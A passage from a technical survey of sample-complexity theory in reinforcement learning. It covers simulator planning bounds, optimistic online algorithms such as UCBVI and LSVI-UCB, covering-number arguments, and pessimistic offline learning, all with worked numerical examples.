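y ≤ √(β/N) × √(2/(1−γ)³ + 2y/(1−γ)²) + 2β/(N(1−γ)²).

Here too the unknown quantity appears on both sides, but on the right it is under a square root. This removes the need for a condition like α < 1. An inequality of the form y ≤ m + √(by) always implies y ≤ 2m + b, because √(by) is at most (b + y)/2. The result is

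y ≤ 2√(2β/((1−γ)³N)) + 6β/((1−γ)²N).

The first term gives the optimal rate, and the second is of the same order or smaller once N exceeds β/(1−γ). Chen and colleagues call this a self-bounding argument.

In the running example with a million samples per pair, α is 1.2, so the inequality of Agarwal and colleagues gives no bound. The new inequality limits the estimation error to 27 on a scale that runs to 100. With 100 million samples per pair, this limit falls to 2.5.

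The next table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its third column assumes a horizon of 100 and 1,000 states.

| Proof | Minimum total samples | Largest regret for which the optimal rate applies | Change to plain planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | S²A/(1−γ)² | 0.32 | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | SA/(1−γ)² | 10 | None |
| *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier* | SA/(1−γ) | 100 | Random rewards or a random margin |
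| Zurek and Chen | SA/(1−γ) | 100 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | SA/(1−γ) | 100 | None |

### A lower bound for every method

Planning in the empirical model therefore achieves the benchmark rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithms, for any ε up to the largest possible value. To prove that no method can improve on this rate, Chen and colleagues use S − 1 machines and one further state for broken machines. Each machine has A start buttons, one of which is slightly better than the rest.

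For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a machine with an ordinary button pressed behaves like the one in the previous section's lower-bound example. It breaks down with probability 0.337% a day and has a value of 75. The best button lowers that probability to 0.300% and raises the value to 77.1. A learner that picks the wrong button on even one machine therefore has a regret above 2 when it starts at that machine.

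The proof considers many versions of this MDP. In one, the first button is best on every machine, and in each of the others, exactly one machine has a different best button. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 8,992 versions. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that a learner cannot reliably tell M possibilities apart until the information in its samples is comparable to log M.

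For any method that uses at most about 1,900 samples per button, at least one version of this example gives regret above 1 with probability at least one quarter. With 1,900 samples, an ordinary button averages 6.4 breakdowns and the best one averages 5.7, but each count varies by about 2.5 by chance.

The upper and lower bounds on the sample size scale the same way with the number of states and actions, the horizon and the accuracy, but their values are far apart. With the constants in Chen and colleagues' proof, bringing the bound on π̂'s estimation error down to 1 takes about 650 million samples per pair, while the lower bound is 1,900.

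This example also explains the threshold of 1/(1−γ) samples per pair. With 100 samples from an ordinary button, there is a 71% chance of seeing no breakdown, so most buttons look perfect and the learner has almost no information for choosing between them.

### When one number is not enough

The grid needs few points because the samples from s affect the other states only through V̂*(s). This requires a table in which each state-action pair has its own observed frequencies. If a linear model or neural network estimates the transition probabilities instead, samples from one state also change the predictions for others, and knowing V̂*(s) no longer makes the remaining values independent of those samples. The bound is also proportional to S, so it is useless when there are infinitely many states. Chen and colleagues write that existing guarantees for models other than tables typically rely on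 highly structured models and remain far from describing deep neural networks.

In tasks that last a fixed number of steps H, backward planning needs no copies if each step has its own transition probabilities and samples. But if the probabilities are the same at every step, one set of samples from s is used to estimate its value with one step left, with two steps left, and so on. The dependence then passes through up to H numbers. A grid for all of them would have (N+1)ᴴ points. The logarithm of that count is H times as large as for a single number, which would raise the required sample size by up to a factor of H. More refined arguments might avoid that increase. Chen and colleagues note that theorists have settled the limits for several major types of MDP but not for all.

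The technique covers policies that are optimal or nearly optimal in the empirical model, because the copies approximate V̂*. It does not automatically cover a policy that the learner chooses from the same data by another rule. Researchers later extended the technique to logged data, where some state-action pairs have far fewer samples than others.

Zurek and Chen mainly study planning for the long-run average reward per step, which has no discount factor and therefore no effective horizon. Their bounds instead use the span, the difference between the highest and lowest state values, which also improves their result for discounted rewards. If a learner can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, as when someone repairs broken machines within a few days, the span is at most D. This is because a learner in the worst state can head for the best one and lose at most D in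 rewards on the way. The required sample size then falls to the order of SAD/((1−γ)²ε²), which is one twentieth of the general figure when D = 5 and the horizon is 100.

For average rewards, Zurek and Chen's bound on regret contains two spans, one from the true MDP and one from the empirical model. The second depends on the samples and can be much larger than the first. They prove that the second span cannot be dropped in general, because plain planning does worse on some MDPs than a bound with only the true span would allow. An earlier method achieves that better bound by converting the problem into a discounted one, but choosing the discount factor requires knowing the true span in advance.

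## Learning while collecting the data

With a simulator, the learner decides how many samples to draw from each state and action before seeing any. A learner that acts in the world gets samples only from the states it reaches, and its current estimates determine which states those are.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.2. A learner starts with the risky action and abandons it once its average observed reward falls below 0. This eventually happens in two thirds of runs, and the learner then misses out on an average of 0.2 in every later round. The learner's estimates are also biased, because the number of draws depends on their outcomes, even though each draw is unbiased. For example, if the learner tries the risky action once and tries it again only after a gain, its average observed reward has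 a mean of −0.04 instead of 0.2. Overestimates tend to get corrected because the learner keeps taking the action and collecting more data on it, but an underestimate can last forever if it makes the learner stop.

This feedback also invalidates leave-one-out analysis. In the simulator setting, the samples from one state affect the rest of the calculation only through that state's estimated value. When the learner collects its own data, they also affect where it goes next. If a machine breaks down on its first few runs, the learner stops using it and visits other states more often. Deleting the machine's transitions from the data does not remove their influence, because the number of samples from every other state still depends on them.

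Backward planning has the same problem, even if every step has its own transition probabilities and samples. With a simulator, having separate samples for each step makes the estimated values for step h + 1 independent of the samples for step h. But when the learner gathers its own data, the transitions at step h determine which states it reaches at step h + 1, and therefore how many samples it has for estimating those values.

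### Adding a bonus to uncertain estimates

The standard model has S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. Transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and H. Regret is now summed over all K episodes.

Choosing actions at random some of the time prevents the learner from abandoning an action forever, but it can be extremely slow. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, instead use optimism, which treats each action as being as good as the data plausibly allow. Their algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), plans backwards in the empirical model and adds a bonus b to every estimate:

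Q̂_h(s, a) = min{r_h(s, a) + P̂V̂_{h+1} + b, H}, with V̂_h(s) = max over a of Q̂_h(s, a).

The bonus shrinks as n grows, where n is the number of visits to that state and action at that step. In each episode, the learner takes the actions with the highest Q̂, then updates the model.

With a large enough bonus, V̂ is very likely to be at least the true optimal value V* everywhere. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose that V̂_{h+1} ≥ V*_{h+1}. Unless the cap H applies, in which case there is nothing to prove,

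Q̂_h − Q*_h = b + P̂V̂_{h+1} − PV*_{h+1} ≥ b + (P̂ − P)V*_{h+1}.

The right-hand side is nonnegative if b is at least the size of the prediction error for V*. Since V* does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality can bound this error. A union bound over the possible values of n accounts for the random number of visits and introduces a logarithm into the bound.

Optimism removes the bracket with π* from the decomposition of regret, because V* − V̂ is never positive when the bonuses work. The regret in an episode is then at most V̂ − V(π̂), the amount by which the learner overestimates the policy it is about to follow. Expanding this difference along the states that the learner visits gives

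regret ≤ Σ(P̂ − P)V̂ + Σb + fresh noise.

The fresh noise comes from transitions in the current episode. The learner computed V̂ before the episode began, so this noise has mean zero given the past and martingale inequalities apply. The bonuses add up slowly because each visit makes the next bonus smaller. The difficult term is (P̂ − P)V̂, in which the same past data determine both factors. (A learner that cannot collect more data does better to subtract the bonus, an approach called pessimism.)

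*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives separate error bounds for V* and V̂, with values scaled between 0 and 1. After n visits, the bound for V* is 2√(log(2SAHK/δ)/n). The bound for V̂ is 8√(S log(2SAHK/δ)/n), which holds for every function of the next state. With S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, H = 20 steps, K = 1 million episodes and δ = 0.05, the first bound falls below 1 after 119 visits and the second after 1.9 million. Using the second bound throughout leads to regret on the order of HS√(AK), which is √(SH) times the optimal rate.

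### How UCBVI handles the dependent term

Azar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by substituting V* for V̂, as in the earlier proof for planning with a simulator:

(P̂ − P)V̂ = (P̂ − P)V* + (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V*).

The first part is no larger than the bonus. For the second, they bound the error in the observed frequency of each possible next state y separately. By Bernstein's inequality, this error is at most about √(P(y)L/n) + L/n, where L is a logarithm.

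If y is common enough that nP(y) is at least H²L, the main part of the error is at most P(y)/H. The common next states together therefore add at most about 1/H of the average overestimate at the next step. Over a whole episode, this multiplies errors by at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ, which is less than 2.72. Each rare next state can add up to about H²L/n, since V̂ may be too high there by as much as H. There can be S rare states, so they can add up to about SH²L/n per visit. Summing 1/n over all visits to one state and action at one step gives about ln K, and there are SAH combinations of state, action and step. The rare states therefore add regret on the order of S²AH³, ignoring logarithms.

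Chen and colleagues attribute the extra factor of S to the dependence between V̂ and the data. The original 2017 analysis covers the case where transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner can pool its samples across steps. This reduces the extra term to S²AH².

The main part of the regret comes from the bonuses. A Hoeffding bonus of about H/√n leads to regret of √(SAH⁴K). A Bernstein bonus is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value. By the same variance argument as in planning with a simulator, the one-step variances under the learner's policy add up to at most H² per episode on average, so the bonuses total about √(KH² × SAH), or √(SAH³K). UCBVI's regret is therefore on the order of

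√(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

The first term matches the lower bound for any method. The second is smaller than the first only when K exceeds about S³AH³, which is 8 × 10¹³ episodes with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. Regret cannot exceed HK, and in this example UCBVI's bound falls below HK only after about four billion episodes.

Later methods lowered this burn-in. Monotonic value propagation (MVP), introduced in 2021, uses a simpler bonus. A Bernstein bonus depends on the variance of V̂, which can be smaller than the variance of V* even when V̂ exceeds V* everywhere. UCBVI adds a further bonus to compensate, whereas MVP's bonus is designed so that raising V̂_{h+1} never lowers the estimate for step h. UCBMQ, a form of Q-learning from the same year, removed the extra factor of S but needed more episodes as H grew. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column uses the same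 example.

| Method | Extra regret | Episodes before the optimal rate applies | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | S²AH³ | S³AH³ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| MVP (2021) | S²AH² | S³AH | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁴ | SAH⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Modified MVP (2023) | None | None | None |

### Counting the possible histories of visits

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du, proves the result in the last row. The proof starts from the fact that, when each step has its own samples, the samples for step h can influence V̂_{h+1} only through the numbers of visits. If all these numbers were fixed in advance, P̂ and V̂ would be independent. A union bound over every possible history of visits would therefore restore independence, but there are far too many histories. For a single state, action and step, a million episodes allow about 2^1,000,000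 histories, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693,000.

Their algorithm reduces the count by recomputing the observed frequencies for each combination of state, action and step only when its number of visits reaches a power of two. Each update uses only the samples since the previous one, which still make up about half of the total. In a million episodes, there are at most 20 updates for each combination. The proof only has to account for the episode in which each update takes place, so the logarithm of the number of possibilities falls from 693,000 to at most 276.

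A profile is a record of how many updates each state, action and step has had before a given episode. The profiles for all K episodes together form a total profile, and Zhang and colleagues show that there are at most

(4SAHK)^(SAH log₂K + 1)

of these. The rest of the argument has three steps.

1. Imagine that, before learning begins, someone draws K next states for every state, action and step and writes them in lists. Whenever the learner takes an action, it receives the next unused entry from the relevant list. This does not change the learning process, but each batch of samples is now a fixed block of a list. In the opening example, the average of the first two entries for the risky action is unbiased, whether or not the learner ever makes the second try.

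2. Fix a total profile. The profile and the blocks for steps h + 1 to H then determine V̂_{h+1}, so it is independent of the blocks for step h, and Freedman's inequality bounds the sum of the prediction errors.

3. Apply a union bound over all total profiles. One of them describes what really happened, so the bound holds for the learner's actual data.

The logarithm of the number of total profiles is still on the order of SAH, or 200,000 in the example, before further logarithmic factors. A logarithm this large is acceptable because the proof applies the union bound to the sum of the errors, not to each error separately. For a fixed profile, SAH independent errors of typical size e partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(SAH) × e. The union bound multiplies this by about √(SAH), giving SAH × e. Adding up separate bounds for the individual errors would give the same result if V̂ were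 fixed, so allowing for the dependence enlarges the bound only by logarithmic factors.

With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is then at most on the order of

min{√(SAH³K log⁵(SAHK/δ)), HK}

for every K ≥ 1. To obtain a single policy, the learner can pick one at random from those it used. Coming within ε of the best policy takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions. Planning with a simulator requires the same order of transitions when each step has its own probabilities, so being able to sample any state on request does not improve the rate.

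The bound is optimal for every K only up to constants and logarithms, which are large here. With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the bound in the example falls below HK only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ episodes. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the constants small. The method must also store a table of transition probabilities, with up to S²AH entries.

### Value functions built from features

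A learner can't fill in a table when there are too many states to visit each one. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes each state-action pair by a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a). In the paper's model, a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The average of any function of the next state is then also linear in φ, so the learner can estimate it by regression, using data from one state to help predict what happens in others.

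Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step, as UCBVI does. At each step it uses all earlier episodes to fit weights w that predict the target

r + V̂_{h+1}(s′)

from φ. It then adds a bonus:

Q̂_h = min{φᵀw + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H}.

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over past visits, plus the identity matrix. The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective number of samples, including those from other states with similar features. In the tabular case, this quantity is the number of visits plus one.

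The regression would be straightforward if V̂_{h+1} were a fixed function. Its noise would then have mean zero given the past, and a bonus multiplier β of about H√d would be enough. But the algorithm computes V̂_{h+1} from the same episodes. Jin and colleagues therefore prove that the error bound holds for every value function that the algorithm could produce. They all have the form

V(s) = min{max over a of [φᵀw + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)], H}

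for some bounded w, β and Λ.

There are infinitely many such functions, so a union bound needs a finite list that represents them. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives the standard definition of such a list, called an ε-covering. An ε-covering of a set is a collection of points such that every member of the set is within ε of at least one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest ε-covering. Here the points are functions, and the distance between two functions is their largest difference in any state. The grid in leave-one-out analysis was also a covering, but of the possible values of a single number.

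The logarithm of the covering number of a ball of radius R in d dimensions is at most d log(1 + 2R/ε), a classical bound that *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) restates. This bound is about 53 for d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The weights w therefore contribute a term proportional to d, and the matrix Λ, which has d² entries, contributes one proportional to d². Both terms appear in the explicit bound in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025), where a second bonus, for staying within safety limits, adds another term of each kind.

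The logarithm of the covering number enters the error bound under a square root, so β rises from about H√d to about Hd. With 100 features, the bonus becomes ten times as large. Most of the increase comes from the bonus itself, because the learner's path determines Λ and the proof has to cover every matrix that could arise. The weights alone would add only d to a logarithm that is already of order d. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also explains this for several learners acting together.

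LSVI-UCB's regret is on the order of √(d³H⁴K), whatever the number of states. With the smaller bonus for a fixed function, the same calculation would give √(d²H⁴K). In the example with 100 features, guaranteeing the same average regret therefore takes 100 times as many episodes with the larger bonus. The bound is most useful when d is small. For a table with 10,000 state-action pairs, d is 10,000, and the bound is about 45,000 times the optimal rate when H = 20.

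The guarantee also depends on how well the linear model fits. If the true transition probabilities and rewards differ from a linear model by up to ζ, Jin and colleagues' bound rises by about ζdH²K. This term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, because more data cannot remove an error in the model.

### Shrinking the set of functions to cover

One way to reduce the regret bound is to leave the bonus out of the value function. ELEANOR, an algorithm by Zanette and colleagues, chooses optimistic weights for all steps together, so its estimates stay linear in φ and the proof need not cover Λ. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) lists its regret as dH√T, where T = HK is the total number of steps, compared with √(d³H³T) for LSVI-UCB. But ELEANOR needs a planning procedure that can solve the joint optimisation problem,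 while LSVI-UCB needs only ordinary regressions.

Another way is to update the value function less often. Some later algorithms use the minimum of several successive optimistic estimates, which is still optimistic and never rises as data arrive. A covering must then represent the weights and matrix of all l estimates. *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs* (2025) therefore bounds the covering number by that of a single estimate raised to the power l, which multiplies the logarithm by l. Rare updates keep l small, much as MVP's doubling rule limits the number of profiles.

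Such arguments can easily go wrong. The first version of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) constructed an over-optimistic value function incorrectly, so its theoretical results did not hold. Two other research groups pointed out the problem. The corrected version uses a rarely updated value function from one of those groups and achieves the optimal rate for linear MDPs, up to logarithmic factors.

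### Splitting the data instead

One could split the episodes into H groups and use a different group for the regression at each step. If this made V̂_{h+1} independent of the data for step h, the covering would be unnecessary and β could fall by a factor of √d. But each regression would use only 1/H of the episodes, which would make its error √H times as large. Splitting would therefore reduce regret only if d were greater than H.

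Kakade, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Variance Reduction Methods for Sublinear Reinforcement Learning*, consider a similar split for tabular problems whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. They estimate the probabilities separately for each step and give a regret of √(H³SAT), which is H times the optimal rate of √(HSAT) for that setting. Their paper carries a notice that it is on hold because of a technical problem, so these bounds are uncertain.

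Splitting the data also does not make the parts fully independent when the learner collects the data itself. The next states in one group of episodes influence later policies, which determine the states the learner visits in the other groups. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues solved, every step already had its own samples, but they still had to account for the numbers of visits.

Collecting fresh data for each new policy removes more of the dependence. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) compares this with reusing old data, for goals such as imitating an expert or visiting states as evenly as possible, in environments whose transition probabilities have a linear structure. One version of its algorithm fixes the policy in each round and then collects a new batch of episodes. This version needs a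 number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴, and its proof must still hold for all possible value estimates. The other version adds one episode per round and reuses all the earlier ones. Its proof must also hold for all possible policies, but it needs only a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. For ε = 0.01, ignoring all other factors, this is 10,000 episodes instead of 100 million.

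*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) avoids a different kind of list, an exponentially large list of policies. In the problem it studies, an adversary sets the losses for each episode in advance, and the learner sees only the total loss after each episode. An earlier method achieved regret proportional to √K, but it had to estimate the average features of every policy in such a list. The best previous computationally efficient method had regret proportional to K^(3/4).

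Liu and colleagues instead keep a region that contains the average features of all possible policies and remove a part only when confidence bounds show that no policy can reach it. This gives regret on the order of d⁵H^(9/2)√K and a computing time polynomial in K, d, H and A. The algorithm no longer has to list the policies, but its proof still uses covering numbers for three classes of functions.

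## Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset, so it can't correct its overestimates by acting on them, the way a learner that collects its own data usually does. If a hospital learns a treatment policy from old patient records, for example, the number of records for each treatment depends on its doctors' past decisions, and some treatments may appear only a few times. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) warns that an overly optimistic policy might recommend treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe.

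### Why uneven data leads to bad choices

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 trials of an action that succeeds 60% of the time, and one trial each of five other actions that succeed 50% of the time. Any of the five that succeeds in its only trial has an average of 1, which is higher than the first action's average of close to 0.6. The chance that all five fail is 1/32, so an analyst who picks the action with the highest average picks a worse one about 97% of the time. The analyst then estimates its value as 1, when its true success rate is 0.5. The average regret is 0.097, close to the full gap of 0.1 between the actions' success rates.

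A million trials of the first action would not change this. But if the 1,005 trials were spread evenly over the six actions, the analyst would choose the wrong action only about 12% of the time.

The typical error is 0.5 for an action with one trial and 0.015 for the action with 1,000 trials. The highest of the five single-trial estimates is 0.97 on average, while the estimate for the action with 1,000 trials is unbiased. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favours the actions with the least data.

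Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for two actions with normally distributed rewards. The better action has a true value of 1 and N − 1 samples, while the other has a true value of 0 and one sample. Picking the action with the higher sample average gives an average regret of at least 0.075, however large N is. For large N, the actual regret is about 0.16.

### Subtracting a margin before choosing

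Pessimism lowers each estimate by a margin that exceeds its likely error, then picks the action with the highest result. With A actions and n_a samples of action a, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give the margin

b_a = √(log(2A/δ)/(2n_a)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within its margin of the true value. The average minus the margin is then a lower confidence bound, which the true value is unlikely to fall below.

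With six actions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.052 for the action with 1,000 trials and 1.66 for the others. The first action's lower bound is usually about 0.55, and it can't be below −0.052 because no average can be below 0. The others' lower bounds are at most −0.66, even after a success, so a pessimistic analyst picks the first action in every possible dataset.

The general argument changes one thing in the decomposition of regret from the first section. Let L(π) = V̂(π) − b(π) be the estimated value of a policy minus its margin, and let π̂ maximise L instead of V̂. Then

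V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises L. The last bracket contains the learned policy, and its size depends on the data in a complicated way. But if every margin covers its error, L(π̂) cannot exceed V(π̂), so this bracket is never positive either. Dropping both leaves

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*) ≤ 2b(π*).

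The proof needs only the sign of the dependent term, not its size. Regret is then limited by the error on the best policy, which is fixed. The margins still have to hold for all actions at once, since the data might select any of them, but this adds only a logarithm. (Optimism leaves the error on the learned policy instead, which shrinks only if the learner can collect more data by following that policy.)

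In the example, the bound on regret is 2 × 0.052, or about 0.105, and it falls to 0.0105 with 100,000 trials of the first action. A guarantee for choosing the action with the highest average has to allow for the largest error of any action, so more trials of the first action can't make it useful.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the inequality also holds when any other policy replaces π*. If one of the actions tried only once really succeeded 90% of the time, a pessimistic analyst would miss it, but the chosen action would still be at most 0.105 worse than the well-tested one.

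### Planning with pessimistic values

In an MDP, the learner can subtract a margin at every planning step. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse value iteration with the update

Q̂(s, a) = max{r(s, a) + γP̂_{s,a}V̂ − b(s, a), 0},

where V̂(s) is the highest Q̂ in state s, and the margin b(s, a) shrinks as the number of samples from that state-action pair grows.

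Suppose γ = 0.9 and the machine's log has 1,000 starts with a button that keeps it running with probability 0.9, and three with a button that keeps it running with probability 0.8. In 51% of such datasets, the log shows no breakdown for the second button. Plain planning then picks that button and reports a value of 10, although its true value is 3.57. With Hoeffding margins, the estimate for the second button falls to 0 and the estimate for the first to about 3.05, so the learner picks the first button, which is better. The first button's estimate is still below its true value of 5.26. Its margin is only 0.42 per day, but the learner subtracts it for every day the machine is expected to run, which lowers the estimate by 2.2.

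The proof first shows that V̂ is a lower bound on the learned policy's true value. Let m be the smallest difference, over all state-action pairs, between the true action value of π̂ and the estimate Q̂. Where Q̂ is 0, the difference cannot be negative. Elsewhere, if the margins cover the prediction errors, Q̂ is at most r + γPV̂, while the true action value is r + γPV(π̂). The difference is therefore at least γ times an average of V(π̂) − V̂, and that average is at least m. If m were negative, then m ≥ γm would have to hold, which is impossible for γ below 1.

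Applying the same reasoning to π* gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [2/(1−γ)] × Σ_s d*(s) b(s, π*(s)).

Here d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy, π*, spends in state s. The bound does not depend on the margins for states and actions that π* never uses.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a version for problems with too many states for a table, which needs no margin for each state. For every candidate policy, the learner keeps all the value functions that fit the data nearly as well as possible, and takes the lowest value they give the policy as its lower bound. It then picks the policy with the highest lower bound. The true value function has to be among the candidate value functions, and the guarantee includes a union bound over the policies and the value functions.

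### What the data have to cover

The bound on regret is useful only if the dataset contains enough samples of what the best policy does. Li and colleagues measure this with the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a)/dᵇ(s, a),

where dᵇ(s, a) is the probability that a sample in the dataset comes from that state and action. In the six-action example, C* is 1,005/1,000, or 1.005. If one of the single-trial actions were the best, it would be 1,005. Earlier theories often required all-policy coverage, which limits this ratio for every policy and so requires enough data on every action.

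The sample size follows from the bound above. A pair with share dᵇ of N samples has a Hoeffding margin of about 1/((1−γ)√(Ndᵇ)), and dᵇ is at least d*/C*. Substituting this gives a bound of about

(1−γ)⁻² × √(C*/N) × Σ_s √d*(s) ≤ (1−γ)⁻² × √(SC*/N).

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for S shares that add up to 1. Regret below ε then takes about SC*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples. Bernstein margins and the variance argument of Azar and colleagues reduce the fourth power to a third, which gives Li and colleagues' rate:

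SC*/((1−γ)³ε²).

The offline guarantee holds for every ε up to the largest possible value, so it has no burn-in, and a proven lower bound has the same order. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100, C* = 2 and ε = 1, the rate gives two billion samples, compared with ten billion for planning with a simulator. The offline guarantee is weaker than the simulator one in that it limits average regret over a given distribution of starting states, not regret from each state. The constants in the two offline bounds are also far apart, at about 3 million in the proof of the guarantee and 1/25,088 in the proof of the lower bound.

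The algorithm does not need C* as an input, and the analyst generally cannot estimate it. In an example from Li and colleagues, one action is taken with probability 1/K in each of K logged episodes, so about 37% of datasets contain no record of it. C* is close to 1 if the usual action is best and equals K if the rare one is, and an analyst with one of these datasets cannot tell which case holds.

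Covering the states where the best policy spends its time can also be insufficient. Suppose the goal is the long-run average reward, and the machine starts in a warehouse that it can leave by only one of several actions. The best policy spends none of its long-run time there, so a dataset could match that policy's long-run behaviour exactly and still not show how to leave. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, prove that learning can then fail no matter how many samples the dataset has of the other states. For such temporary states, on the order of T² samples per state are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the longest average time that the best policy takes to reach a suitably chosen central state. This number does not grow as the required accuracy increases.

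*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reviews a setting in which the error falls faster with more data because the objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy. Under single-policy coverage, pessimism achieves an error proportional to 1/N in this setting, so halving the error takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the estimates, so a small estimation error leads to a loss proportional to its square.

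### Separate data or reused data

The margins in these proofs have to cover the prediction error (P̂ − P)V̂, and here too the same samples determine both P̂ and V̂. An earlier analysis of pessimistic value iteration by Rashidinejad and colleagues avoided this dependence by using fresh data in each of about 1/(1−γ) iterations, and it needed SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples. Li and colleagues reuse all the data in every iteration and restore independence in the proof with leave-one-out copies of the model. Reusing the data removes one factor of the horizon from the sample requirement and Bernstein margins remove another, so at a horizon of 100 each change reduces the requirement 100-fold.

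For tasks with H steps and different transition probabilities at each step, Li and colleagues change the algorithm instead. As in online learning, the sample counts at later steps depend on what happened at earlier ones. Xie and colleagues had dealt with this by dividing the episodes into H groups, one for each step. Li and colleagues need only two groups:

1. Count how often each state appears at each step in the second half of the episodes.
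2. Reduce each count n to n − 10√(n log(HS/δ)), or to zero if this is negative. The first half is then very likely to contain at least that many samples of the state.
3. Draw that many samples at random from the first half, and plan with them.

The second half determines the sample counts, so the counts are independent of the transitions used for planning. With 1,000 states, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, a count of 10,000 falls to about 6,400, and any count below about 1,290 becomes zero. The next table omits constants and logarithms, and its last column also assumes C* = 2 and ε = 1.

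| Method | Transitions needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for each step (Xie and colleagues) | H⁶SC*/ε² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Variance reduction (Xie and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Two halves (Li and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² | 3.2 × 10⁸ |

Using separate data and using Hoeffding margins each add a factor of H to the first row. Variance reduction achieves the optimal rate only when ε is very small.

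Li and colleagues also tested pessimistic planning on a gambling problem. A player bets on coin flips that come up heads 45% of the time, and wins on reaching 50 dollars. Over ten runs, pessimistic planning had lower regret than plain planning from every starting balance, and its regret fell roughly as 1/√N. They set the constant in the margins to 0.05, whereas the theory suggests 16, so the experiment supports much smaller margins than the proof allows.

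### Evaluating every policy at once

Estimating the value of every policy accurately would make the dependence harmless. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, determine how much more data this takes. They study H-step tasks whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. They measure coverage by d_m, the smallest average share of the data for any state-action pair that the logging policy uses. A single rare pair makes d_m small, even if the best policy never uses that pair.

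| Policies whose estimates must all be within ε | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| All policies | H²S/(d_m ε²) |
| Policies near the empirical optimum | H²/(d_m ε²) |

The first row is a lower bound for any method that estimates the transition probabilities. The second is an upper bound for planning in the empirical model, and it applies to any policy whose estimated value is within √(H/S) of the highest.

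The factor of S comes from policies that fit the sampling errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely next states and 1,000 samples, the absolute errors in the observed frequencies added up to about 0.74. Suppose the learner can choose a reward of 1 or 0 in each of these states. One policy takes the reward of 1 in exactly the states that the sample overrepresents, so its estimated value is too high by half of 0.74, or 0.37. For a policy fixed in advance, the typical error is at most 0.016.

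A learner that maximises estimated value would never pick this policy, because doing so would give up a reward of 1 in the other states. The gap between the two rows therefore reflects how the analyst chooses a policy. Maximising estimated value creates dependence only on policies near the empirical optimum, and a proof can cover these without a factor of S in its main term. If the analyst might pick any policy after seeing the data, the proof has to cover every policy, which brings in the factor of S.

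The same distinction applies to reward functions. Yin and Wang prove that learning good policies for K reward functions listed in advance involves a factor of log K instead of S, but covering every possible reward function brings back the factor of S. For 1,000 reward functions, log K is 6.9.

The proof for near-optimal policies also avoids the large grid over H numbers that leave-one-out analysis would otherwise need here. Yin and Wang use a single copy of the model for each state s, in which the state's reward at step t is V*_t(s) − V*_{t+1}(s), where V*_t(s) is its true optimal value at that step. One copy is enough because these rewards do not depend on the data. However, they are not exactly right for the empirical model, and the mismatch adds an error on the order of H^2.5 √S/(n d_m) after n episodes.

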